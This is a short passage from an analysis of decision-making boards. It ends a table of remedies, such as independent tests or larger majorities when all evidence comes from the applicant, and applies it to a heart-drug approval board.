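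| all the evidence comes from the applicant | an independent test, or a larger majority if the applicant can improve its evidence | judgement for the test; theorem for the majority, under Alonso and Câmara's assumptions |

Many boards fit more than one row. The heart-drug board, for example, has a known expert, but all its evidence comes from the company. If the board could make only one change, an independent test would help more if the main weakness is the company's evidence, and a right to abstain would help more if the main weakness is the members' ability to interpret it.
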